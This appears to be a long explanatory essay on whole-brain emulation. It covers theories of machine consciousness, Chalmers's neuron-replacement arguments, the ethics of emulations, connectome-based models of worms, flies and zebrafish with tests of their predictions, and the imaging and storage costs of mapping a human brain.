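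Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the claim on systems small enough to analyse. They showed that a basic computer could reproduce everything a simple circuit did without matching its causal structure. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the circuit had four logic gates and the computer simulating it had 117. The circuit formed a single system with phi above zero, while the computer as a whole had a phi of zero. The small structures within the computer would have been the same whatever it was simulating. Applying this result to a supercomputer with billions of transistors is an extrapolation, though the theory gives a reason for it.

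*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* illustrates why feedback matters with a device that has two memory cells, A and B, and displays the value of A. At each step, A takes B's old value, and B takes A's old value, reversed if the input is 1.

| Moment | Input | A (displayed) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | – | 0 | 1 |

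An engineer could build a second device with eight cells, a new pair for each of the four moments, and wire each pair to the next. It would display the same 0, 0, 1, 0, and would match the first device for any other inputs over those four moments. But it has no feedback, and integrated information theory gives every system without feedback a phi of zero. Tononi and Koch accept that a large enough network of this kind could behave exactly like a human being, at least for a limited time, and feel nothing.

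Critics turned this into an objection known as the unfolding argument. Scientists test theories of consciousness by asking people what they experience. If the looped and unlooped systems always give the same answers, no such test could show that only one of them is conscious. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the argument as still debated. Tononi and Koch defend the theory by arguing that scientists should validate it on people and then extend it to unfamiliar cases. They cite experiments in which researchers sent a magnetic pulse into the cortex. The response was widespread and complex in people who were awake, but local or uniform in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. These results are useful evidence about human brains, but the brains' activity and behaviour changed along with their causal structure. The results therefore cannot show which of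 these would matter in a machine that had some of them without the others.

Kanai and Ma also question whether transistors are the right units for analyzing a computer. Its natural units might be combinations of transistors, and it might also support experience at that coarser level. Integrated information theory excludes this possibility through its rule that only the system with the highest phi is conscious, so its conclusion about simulations depends heavily on that rule.

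The theory allows for consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious. *The Problem with Phi* attributes the same view to Tononi and Koch for neuromorphic devices, whose physical circuits are connected like a brain's. The same emulation could therefore be conscious on one machine but not on another.

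### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

According to substrate independence, a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Chalmers defends a version of this for consciousness. He defines a system's organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. He claims that two systems have the same experiences if they share the same organisation at a level fine enough to determine everything they are disposed to do.

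He begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon copy of a person's brain has the same organisation but feels nothing. He then imagines surgeons gradually turning the person into the copy. They replace one neuron with a chip that receives the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same responses. They then replace its neighbour, link the two chips directly, and continue until only chips remain. The person behaves normally throughout, because the organisation never changes.

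If the silicon copy at the end of the replacement feels nothing, consciousness must have disappeared along the way. It might have vanished all at once, but then replacing a single neuron would have ended all experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, since no known fundamental law of nature has such a sudden break. The alternative is that consciousness faded gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, a man halfway through the replacement, at a basketball game. Joe says that the players' shirts are bright red and that the crowd is giving him a headache, but he experiences only pale pink and a very mild twinge. He is awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that Joe's experience never faded, so the silicon copy was conscious.

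Some patients do deny that they are blind. Chalmers replies that their powers of judgement are damaged, whereas Joe's work as well as anyone's.

In a second argument, Chalmers supposes that the copy sees blue where the original person sees red. If surgeons replaced the brain with chips in ten stages, at least one stage would have to change the colour noticeably, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. Suppose they install the chips for that stage beside the living tissue and add a switch between the two. Each time they flip it, the apple the person is looking at changes from red to blue or back again in their experience. But the brain's organisation stays the same, so the person never remarks on the change or even pauses. Chalmers finds these "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) even less believable than fading ones. He adds that the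 molecules in our neurons change constantly, so if such details affected experience without affecting function, the colours we see might already be changing without our noticing.

### The premises that opponents reject

Seth's point about metabolism gives a reason to doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers answers that his principle covers only systems with the same organisation, so it would hold even if silicon could not reproduce that organisation. The principle may still not help engineers. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar materials can have the organisation that consciousness requires.

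Searle denied that the person's beliefs would stay the same. He imagined a patient who goes blind during the replacement and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly saying that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain would correspond to the patient's new belief, because the remaining neurons do what they always did and the chips do only what the neurons they replaced did. Anyone who thinks that beliefs depend on what the brain does should find this reply convincing.

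Tononi and Koch's theory conflicts with the premise that consciousness cannot change suddenly. They predict that if the fibres joining the brain's two halves gradually weakened, a tiny further change would at some point split one mind into two, when the phi of each half overtook the phi of the whole. Phi can change smoothly while the system with the highest phi changes abruptly, much as a slow shift in votes can suddenly produce a different winner. On their theory, a sudden loss of experience would be less arbitrary than Chalmers suggests.

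Other critics reject the premise that Joe would notice. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) considers a case in which the replaced part sends exactly the same signals as before to the front of the brain. If introspection depends on those signals, it would miss the change. An essay on downes.ca argues that people who doubt that silicon can be conscious already distrust a fully replaced person's claim to have experiences. They need a reason to trust Joe, who is halfway to the same condition, and Chalmers's argument doesn't provide one.

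This last objection seems to me the most damaging.

Chalmers has a strong case against anyone who trusts people's reports about their own experience and also thinks that a system's material matters even when it makes no difference to function. His case is much weaker against someone who expects those reports to become wrong once the material changes.

The argument also needs an extra step to apply to emulation. Chalmers's chips sit in the brain and are physically connected as the neurons were, so integrated information theory could allow them to be conscious. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) therefore changes the story so that tiny robots relay each neuron's signals to an outside computer, which simulates more and more of the brain until no physical feedback between neurons is left. The patient is Giulio Tononi, the theory's founder, who doesn't know about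 the procedure. "Twin Tononi" continues to defend the theory and insist that he is conscious. When a brain scan reveals the truth, he has to doubt the scan, deny his own consciousness or give up his objection to simulated minds.

The real Tononi can answer that his twin is mistaken, but he and Koch treat a person's knowledge of their own consciousness as the one thing beyond doubt. Shanahan points out that people don't claim to be conscious because they have measured their phi. The same chain of causes leads Tononi and his twin to make the claim, so it is hard to see why only one of them would be entitled to make it.

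### What an emulation's reports could show

A perfect emulation of a person would say it was conscious, because it would copy the processes that make the person say so. Searle, Seth, Tononi and Chalmers could all predict this. Suppose someone puts the chance that the emulation is conscious at 30 percent. The emulation would claim to be conscious whether or not it was, so the chance after hearing the claim is 0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1), which is still 30 percent.

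Medical tests would not settle whether an emulation is conscious. The magnetic pulse experiments led to a score for the complexity of the cortex's response, which doctors could use on patients who cannot speak. A good emulation would reproduce that response and score as highly as an awake person, even though the theory that inspired the test implies that the emulation feels nothing. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doubts that measurements that work on human brains would necessarily work on machines.

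Researchers could learn more by altering the emulation. They could cut the feedback connections in its visual areas, block one neuromodulator or disable part of the prefrontal cortex, then ask what it saw. By repeating this from the same starting state, they could find out which processes make a person report an experience, and which make the reports confident, vague or mistaken. This would not prove that the emulation was conscious, but it could count against a theory of consciousness if the process the theory relies on turned out to play no part in what people say about their experiences.

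Some of the theory's predictions would remain untestable. According to Tononi and Koch, a neuron that happens to be silent still contributes to experience, but one that a drug has prevented from firing does not. Suppose researchers disabled only those neurons in an emulation that would have stayed silent for the next second anyway. Every other neuron would behave as before, so the emulation would speak as before. The theory implies that the same intervention in a living brain would change the person's experience, but the person could not report the change during that second.

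### How to treat an emulation that might be conscious

Anders Sandberg proposed a precautionary rule, the principle of assuming the most, in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014). Under this rule, people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, including pain relief, and an emulated person would get the consideration owed to a person.

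One of Shanahan's thought experiments explains the appeal of this rule. Someone tortures Twin Tononi, then switches the biological brain back on with its memories updated. Tononi remembers the pain and complains, although his theory implies that nobody felt it. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before the switch back. Shanahan expects that even the poorest supporter of the theory would refuse. A small doubt would be reason enough to refuse, so this does not show that the theory is false. Researchers who run an emulation take the same risk on another being's behalf.

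Precaution might, however, prolong experiments on real mice, which almost certainly feel pain. Researchers hope to use emulations in place of laboratory animals, but they would have less reason to switch if each emulated mouse needed the same protection as a real one. The rule is also hard to apply to incomplete models. A crude simulation of a fly may have none of the fly's mental properties, while a faulty emulation of a person might suffer in ways that the person never did.

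Copying makes the problem larger. Kanai and Ma hold that two machines with the relevant organisation would be two separate instances of the conscious process. If a company ran a billion copies of an emulation and each had a 1 percent chance of being conscious, a simple calculation of expected harm would count them as ten million people. Sandberg's rule, applied literally, would count them as a billion. If none of the copies felt anything, giving them this weight would harm people who do.

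In the McGovern Institute article, Catherine Liang lists further questions that emulated people raise about consent, ownership and legal rights. A volunteer can agree to a scan, but the resulting emulation may not want to be an experimental subject, and it cannot leave. Its operators could at least block its pain signals, give it a way to ask them to stop, and save its state instead of deleting it. These measures cost little compared with building the emulation, and researchers could adopt them without first deciding whether Searle or Chalmers was right.

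## Whether a wiring diagram is enough: worms, flies and fish

People who hope to copy the brain without explaining it can already test their plan on small animals, because researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of the fruit fly. The worm has only about 300 neurons, so it should have been easy to emulate if a wiring diagram and a general rule for how neurons fire were enough. Its wiring diagram was published in 1986, but nobody has yet built an emulation of the worm that neuroscientists accept.

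### Forty years with the worm's wiring

In 2025 the magazine Asterisk published a history of attempts to simulate the worm, written by a researcher who is working on a new attempt. Two teams planned ambitious models in the late 1990s but never built them. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control the worm's movement. Their simulated worm responded to a virtual poke on the head but did little else. The group knew how the neurons were connected but not their electrical properties, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm respond as a real one would. Many other values might have produced the same response, so matching the worm's output did not show that the values were correct.

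The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open project that a scattered group of academics started in 2011. It links simulations of the worm's neurons and body. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that its builders had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to infer the rest from similar channels in other species. In the version they describe, the simulated neurons drive the body but get no signals back from it, so the worm can't feel its own movements. It crawls in a basic way, but it can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. According to Asterisk, OpenWorm has made no substantial progress towards simulating the whole brain in the past ten years because the data don't exist.

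David Dalrymple, then at MIT, tried to collect such data in a project called Nemaload. He wanted to use optogenetics, which involves genetically altering neurons so that light switches them on or off. By disturbing the neurons of living worms many thousands of times, he hoped to learn how each one affected the others. He gave up in 2012, when the tools were still immature. The established alternative, measuring a neuron's voltage with a tiny electrode, can record from only about three neurons at once.

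### Measuring how signals travel

Eleven years later, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, carried out an experiment much like the one Dalrymple had wanted. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still, switched on one neuron every 30 seconds and watched how the others reacted. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

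They then built a computer model from the connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to determine whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. They stimulated the same neurons in the model and compared the results.

The wiring helped somewhat, since pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did respond more strongly on average. But when the researchers compared the predicted and measured sizes of every response, R², a score that equals 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero. This means the model's predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

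To find out why, Randi and colleagues let software choose the best strength and sign for each connection in the wiring diagram, without adding new connections. Agreement improved but was still poor, so wrong guesses about strength probably weren't the whole problem. They also tested 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside their synapses. Signals in these worms followed the wiring more closely, though still not well.

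The wiring diagram misses some of the effects of a neuron called RID. RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the model predicted that three types of neuron in the head would not respond to it. In normal worms, all three responded strongly when the researchers switched RID on, while in the mutants the responses were weak or absent. The three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID releases. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by neuropeptides. Some of these signals took less than a second, so modellers can't treat neuropeptides merely as a slow background influence.

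The experiment has limits. The altered worms crawled at less than a fifth of normal speed when free to move, so their signals may not have been normal either. The model also relied on standard assumptions about timing that may be wrong. Neuropeptides drift easily across a worm a millimetre long, but Randi and colleagues point out that their effects might be slower or weaker in a larger brain. In this respect, a worm could be harder to simulate from its wiring diagram than a mouse.

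The results are strong evidence that a nervous system can't be copied from its synapses alone, but weaker evidence that it can't be copied at all, because modellers can add the missing chemical signals. Biologists have already identified 461 pairings of a worm neuropeptide with the receptor it activates, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Combined with a map of which neurons make these molecules, the pairings amount to a second wiring diagram.

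### The newest worm models

Recent worm models do more than OpenWorm, but each is still incomplete. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects simulated neurons to a body and its surroundings in both directions, and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Their networks predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, but do not represent its senses or behaviour.

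Other modellers have begun to simulate stimulation experiments. *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data* describes a model that is trained on recordings and lets each neuron depend only on the neurons that connect to it. The modellers activated a simulated neuron called AVE and tracked the effect on another, AVA. Randi and colleagues had found a clear response between the same two types of neuron in living worms. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates stimulating each of a core set of movement neurons in turn and compares the results with Randi's map.

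Such comparisons are more informative than a realistic crawl, because a model can reproduce the crawl through the wrong mechanism. But these movement neurons are a small part of the worm, and no model has yet predicted all of Randi's map from the worm's structure.

### Turning the fly's connectome into a running model

The best results so far for supporters of copying the brain come from the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues built their point-neuron model from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female's brain, but much of the model is assumed rather than measured.

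| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Measured in microscope images |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Predicted by software from the look of its synapses |
| Strength of a connection | Assumed to be proportional to its number of synapses |
| Effect of a single synapse | One value for the whole brain, which the researchers were free to set |
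| Threshold, leak and delays | Taken from earlier studies and identical in every neuron |
| Activity without any stimulus | Assumed to be zero |
| Gap junctions, neuropeptides, hunger and other internal states | Left out |

The researchers concentrated on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network until MN9 fired. To check whether this depended on the fly's actual wiring, they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. MN9 fired in every run with the real strengths but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones.

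### How its predictions fared in living flies

Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift it and that activating the other 95 would not. In the flies, 10 of the 11 lifted it, and so did 4 of the 95.

The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Because most neurons have nothing to do with the proboscis, guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92 types, or 87 percent. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that did lift the proboscis, which is a more informative result than its overall score.

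Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test were correct. Without the 106-type experiment, which had many easy negatives, the figure falls to 84 percent. These figures are preferable to those in press reports, which vary. The predictions cover only feeding and the grooming of the antennae, and most concern whether a neuron responds or matters at all, not how fast it fires. The researchers did not expect the firing rates to be accurate.

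Some of the successes were surprising enough to be stronger evidence for the model than the percentages. Little was known about how a group of taste neurons called Ir94e affected feeding, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that they would instead discourage feeding, but would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar. Both predictions proved correct. The model also predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a grooming neuron, even though 78 synapses connect them directly. Recordings from living flies confirmed this. The likely reason is that the touch neurons also excite three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, an effect that counting the direct synapses would not reveal.

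The model's failures follow from its assumptions. A neuron type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, apparently by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Every neuron in the model starts silent, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also missed Usnea, a type necessary for feeding. When the researchers blocked a gene in Usnea alone that neurons need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off. This suggests that Usnea works partly through neuropeptides, which the model omits.

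The worm and fly results come from very different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. In the worm, Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. In the fly, Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short, strong pathways from a sense to a movement. A wiring diagram seems to be a good guide to the main pathways through a nervous system but a poor guide to how strongly neurons respond to each other.

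### Eon Systems' fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that his team had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". A video of the fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and then eating drew millions of views.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more careful account. Shiu is a member of the team, and the brain is his published model. Other researchers had built the body, a simulated fly with 87 joints called NeuroMechFly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches and tastes into activity in the brain's sensory neurons, then converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body.

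The connectome determined which output neurons became active when the fly tasted food or gathered virtual dust, but it did not produce the movements. FlyWire covers the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs. Eon's engineers therefore used walking controllers trained to imitate real flies, and chose by hand how strongly each output neuron should affect speed or turning. The company compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. It also describes the activity in the fly's visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'", because that activity had little influence on what the fly did.

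The 91 percent is the share of correct predictions in Shiu's 2024 paper, whose model had no simulated body, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, so it does not describe the fly in the video. The newspaper also traces a 95 percent figure to Eon's announcements and says it does not appear in Shiu's paper. By mid-October 2026, the newspaper had found no peer-reviewed publication on the combined system.

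The harshest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body already trained to walk and groom will make almost any signal look like behaviour, even random numbers. To validate an emulation, researchers would have to compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly. The foundation adds that an upload should carry a particular individual's memories, and that a model without them is generic.

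*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington, shows how serious the first problem is. The group connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained another network to translate between them. The fly walked convincingly. But a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons altogether, so the instructions for walking on six legs can't have been in the worm's wiring and came from the trained network instead. Brunton told The Transmitter, "We need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work."

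Eon's demonstration is different, because its engineers did not train a network to compensate for the wrong brain, and Shiu's model had already passed tests of its own. But a realistic walk is not evidence for a brain model that doesn't control the walking. Eon concedes in its technical account that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough for a fly's full range of behaviour. Eon should not have used the word "upload", because it implies that a particular fly's mind is now running on a computer. Nobody tested whether the model had kept anything the original fly had learnt, and Andregg acknowledged that the model could not form long-term memories.

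### A fly with a nerve cord

Newer connectomes remove one of Eon's difficulties. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, published in Nature in June 2026. Google's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* uses a similar map of a male to trace a pathway from the eyes towards the neurons that control movement.

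Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the female map into a model of 172,433 neurons. They kept all of Shiu's constants and at first adjusted nothing. They tested 15 pathways with known functions, defining success in advance and then stimulating the start of each pathway. Seven passed. The model generally carried a signal when the pathway supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input.

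Several failures had identifiable causes. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jump muscle's motor neuron, because in a living fly the two are joined partly by gap junctions, which are electrical connections that the map does not include. When the researchers added this connection by hand, the signal got through. Other pathways worked only when the neurons had some background activity.

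The smell system failed more severely. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 percent of the neurons in a region involved in learning. In the model, any smell activated 68 percent, and the activity continued after the smell was gone. The software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases had also mistaken two inhibitory cells for excitatory ones. To make the activity realistic, the researchers had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of the value implied by its synapse count.

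Minnick and colleagues also put their model into the NeuroMechFly body and placed it in mazes with smells to find. They wrote fixed rules to connect brain and body, and repeated the test after shuffling which neurons were connected, keeping the body and the rules the same. The fly with real wiring reached 95 percent of the smells, and the fly with shuffled wiring reached 18 percent. When they replayed the first fly's leg commands with its senses off, it reached only 2 percent. Eon reported no such comparison. The shuffled test helps answer Carboncopies' objection, and is the best evidence that a fly's wiring, and not just its simulated body, contributes to behaviour in a model like this.

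This is still not an emulation of a fly. Stimulating one of the seven successful pathways on one side makes a living fly turn towards that side. The simulated pathway passed because it activated the leg neurons on the correct side, but this turned the simulated body the wrong way.

### The larval zebrafish

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work in a living animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the most complete recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain, compared with roughly half of the worm's neurons. But the recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, and usually take 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch individual spikes.

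In *ZAPBench* (2025), Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues turned one such recording into a public contest. They filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it saw various moving patterns. Contestants build models that use a stretch of this activity to predict roughly the next 30 seconds. The first entries did better than simple guesses, such as assuming each neuron would stay at its average activity, but left plenty of room for improvement. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) tries the same task with a network that works directly on the three-dimensional film, without first separating it into neurons.

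These are output-matching models and contain no map of the fish's synapses. The contest matters for emulation because a team is also mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain, which will let modellers test whether knowing the wiring improves their predictions. In the worm, by contrast, the recordings and the connectomes came from different animals. ZAPBench can't show whether a model has the right causes, though, because it tests predictions of undisturbed activity rather than of responses to perturbation.

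A few models already use the fish's wiring, though only for parts of the brain. The most successful one models the circuit that keeps the eyes still between movements. The brain sends this circuit brief commands, and the circuit has to add them up. After "10 degrees right" and "4 degrees left", for example, it must hold the eyes 6 degrees to the right. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues reconstructed the wiring of this part of the brainstem and used it to predict how the neurons encode eye position. The predictions agreed well with recordings. This circuit was a good place to start because its job is unusually simple and depends heavily on the pattern of connections, but for the same reasons it isn't typical of the brain.

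Research on zebrafish also suggests that mapping only neurons may not be enough. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues studied fish whose swimming no longer seemed to move them forward. The fish eventually stopped trying, and the researchers found that glial cells had accumulated signals of the failed attempts. A model that included every neuron but no glia might not reproduce this behavior.

### Different settings, same activity

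Even with good recordings, a modeller may not be able to find the right values for a brain's neurons and synapses. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder demonstrated this in 2004 with a circuit from the stomach of crabs and lobsters, in which a few neurons produce a three-part rhythm that moves food through the gut. The researchers built a model with three types of cell, then varied the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses to make more than 20 million versions. About 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range that biologists had measured in living animals. Some of these had strong synapses where others had weak ones or none.

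This is called parameter degeneracy, and it helps the crab because its digestion doesn't depend on every synapse being exactly right. But it is a serious problem for anyone trying to simulate the crab's nervous system, because a model with the wrong settings can match every recording and still respond wrongly when something changes.

A small circuit shows why, and how a perturbation test helps. Suppose neuron C receives a signal from A, both directly and through B, and that B always copies A. The strength of the direct route is w₁ and that of the route through B is w₂, so:

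C = w₁A + w₂B

| w₁ | w₂ | C when A is 1 | C when A is 1 and B is switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Because C is always four times A, a researcher could record the circuit for years without learning which row is correct, but could find out by switching off B once.

Knowing the wiring makes the problem smaller, because it rules out connections that do not exist. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published a model of the fly's visual system, which Eon later included in its demonstration. They took the wiring from the connectome and assumed that all neurons of the same type have the same properties. That left only 734 numbers to find for tens of thousands of neurons. They set these by training the model to detect motion, not by fitting it to recordings, and it still predicted the responses of many real neurons. This approach needs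 a good guess about what a circuit is for, which is easier to make for motion vision than for most of the brain.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have worked out in theory how much recording a modeller would need. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", as a stand-in for a brain. They gave a second network, the "student", the same wiring but not the properties of the teacher's neurons, and trained it to do the teacher's task. The student often learnt the task, but its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When the researchers also trained it to match recordings from a small sample of the teacher's neurons, its other neurons usually came to behave like the teacher's too.

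The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on how many neurons there were. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is a mixture of 20 patterns, recording some tens of neurons might be enough. This is encouraging, since nobody can record all of a large brain. But the student had a perfect connectome and the right equation for its neurons, and modellers of real brains have neither. In Randi's worms, signals travelled along routes that no connectome contains.

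### Why the problem grows with the brain

The structure-to-function problem is how to work out neurons' behaviour from their wiring and molecules alone. In a worm or a fish larva, researchers can partly avoid it by recording and stimulating the neurons directly. In a mouse they can't, because light penetrates only about three-quarters of a millimetre into living brain tissue with current techniques, according to Asterisk. The largest recordings in mice cover around a million neurons, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at about 1 percent of the brain.

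Mapping the wiring has no such limit, because a preserved brain doesn't move or die and researchers can take years to photograph it. Mapping a mouse's brain would mainly take a lot of money and machines. Someone may therefore finish a mouse's connectome long before anyone can record most of the animal's neurons. A modeller would then have to infer how the unrecorded neurons behave.

Shiu's model uses a crude rule to get from structure to function. It multiplies the number of synapses between two neurons by a constant to set the strength of their connection. This works surprisingly well for feeding, but it was wrong by a factor of nearly seven for the one class of synapse in the smell system that Minnick and colleagues had to weaken. They noticed the error only because other biologists had measured how many neurons respond to a smell in living flies. A similar error would go unnoticed in a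 part of a mouse's brain where nobody had recorded neural activity.

A better rule would probably use molecules, such as the receptors at each synapse and the ion channels in each type of neuron, as well as synapse counts. But a rule learnt from small animals might not carry over to mammals. Insects and mammals use different chemicals for some of the same jobs. For example, a fly's motor neurons excite its muscles with glutamate, while a mouse's use acetylcholine. Zebrafish are a better source of rules for a mouse because they are also vertebrates, though they lack the layered cortex of mammals.

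### The experiment that would decide it

To test whether copying a brain works, researchers need an animal with fewer than a million neurons, along with its wiring diagram, recordings of its neural activity and data on the effects of stimulation. They don't yet have all three kinds of data for any such animal.

| Animal | Wiring | Most complete recordings | Effects of stimulating neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
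| Worm | About ten maps of the brain | About half of all neurons | Two-thirds of the pairs in the head, combined from 113 worms |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of the brain, some with the nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Selected circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | Several brains imaged, with proofreading under way in 2025 | About 80 percent of the brain | Selected circuits |

Ideally, all the measurements would come from the same individual. Researchers would record its brain while switching hundreds or thousands of neurons on and off, then preserve the brain and map its synapses, receptors and neuropeptides. They would fit the model to some of the stimulation results and withhold the rest. The modellers would have to publish their predictions before anyone looked at the withheld results, including predictions for neurons that were not stimulated in the results used for fitting.

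Interpreting the model's score would require two comparisons. The first is with the score of the same model after its wiring has been shuffled, a test Minnick and colleagues used, and it would show whether the connectome had contributed. The second is with the animal itself. Its responses vary, so the best possible score is the accuracy with which one half of those responses predicts the other half.

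A model that approached that score would be the first good evidence that engineers can emulate a whole nervous system without a theory of what it computes. If the model failed despite having the wiring, the molecules and plenty of recordings, something important would still be missing, and supporters of copying would have to copy finer detail.

Even a successful model would not settle whether a connectome is enough to simulate a mouse's brain, because the researchers would have fitted the model to recordings from the same brain it simulates. They would then have to map a second animal's brain and predict the effects of stimulation from its structure alone, using only the rules learnt from the first. Correct predictions would justify trying the same method on a mouse. If the model worked only after the researchers added extensive recordings from the second animal, a mouse's connectome would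 not be enough to simulate its brain.

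## What a human brain would demand in data, money and computing

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and about 30 million times the volume. To copy one, researchers would have to photograph it, store the images, trace the neurons and find a computer that could run the resulting simulation. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the size of each task.

### Photographing and storing a brain

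The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across to trace neurons and find their synapses. At 10 nanometres, 100,000 voxels fit along one millimetre, so a cubic millimetre holds 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, of them. At two bytes each, the voxels take up 2 petabytes of storage, or 2 million gigabytes.

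| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1–1.4 million mm³ |
| Voxels at 10 nanometres | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1–1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Storage | 1 exabyte (1,000 petabytes) | 2–2.8 zettabytes (2,000–2,800 exabytes) |
| Storage after 128-fold compression | 8 petabytes | 16–22 exabytes |

The uncompressed images of one human brain would fill 12 to 18 percent of the 16 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give as the world's digital storage in 2025. The compression in the last row is the best that the program EM-compressor has achieved without spoiling the later tracing. With it, a few of the largest data centres could store the images.

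Moving the data is also feasible. Photographing a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression, and Google has moved up to 13,000 terabits a second inside a data centre.

The microscopes are a bigger problem. One of the fastest electron microscopes, with 91 beams, images up to 200 million voxels a second, allowing for stoppages. It would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to image a mouse brain, so 20 microscopes would need four years. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 2,400 times as long, or about 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a somewhat higher estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for ten years. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, those microscopes would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

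### One cubic millimetre of human brain

As of 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Surgeons had removed it from the temporal cortex of a woman with epilepsy. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. It contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, in 1.4 petabytes of data. Software traced the neurons, but people proofread only 104 of them.

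Tracing software makes mistakes by breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two together. Even rare mistakes matter because an axon crosses so many images. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices, each 20 nanometres thick. If the software made one mistake per 50,000 slices on average, it would trace just 37 percent of such axons without a mistake.

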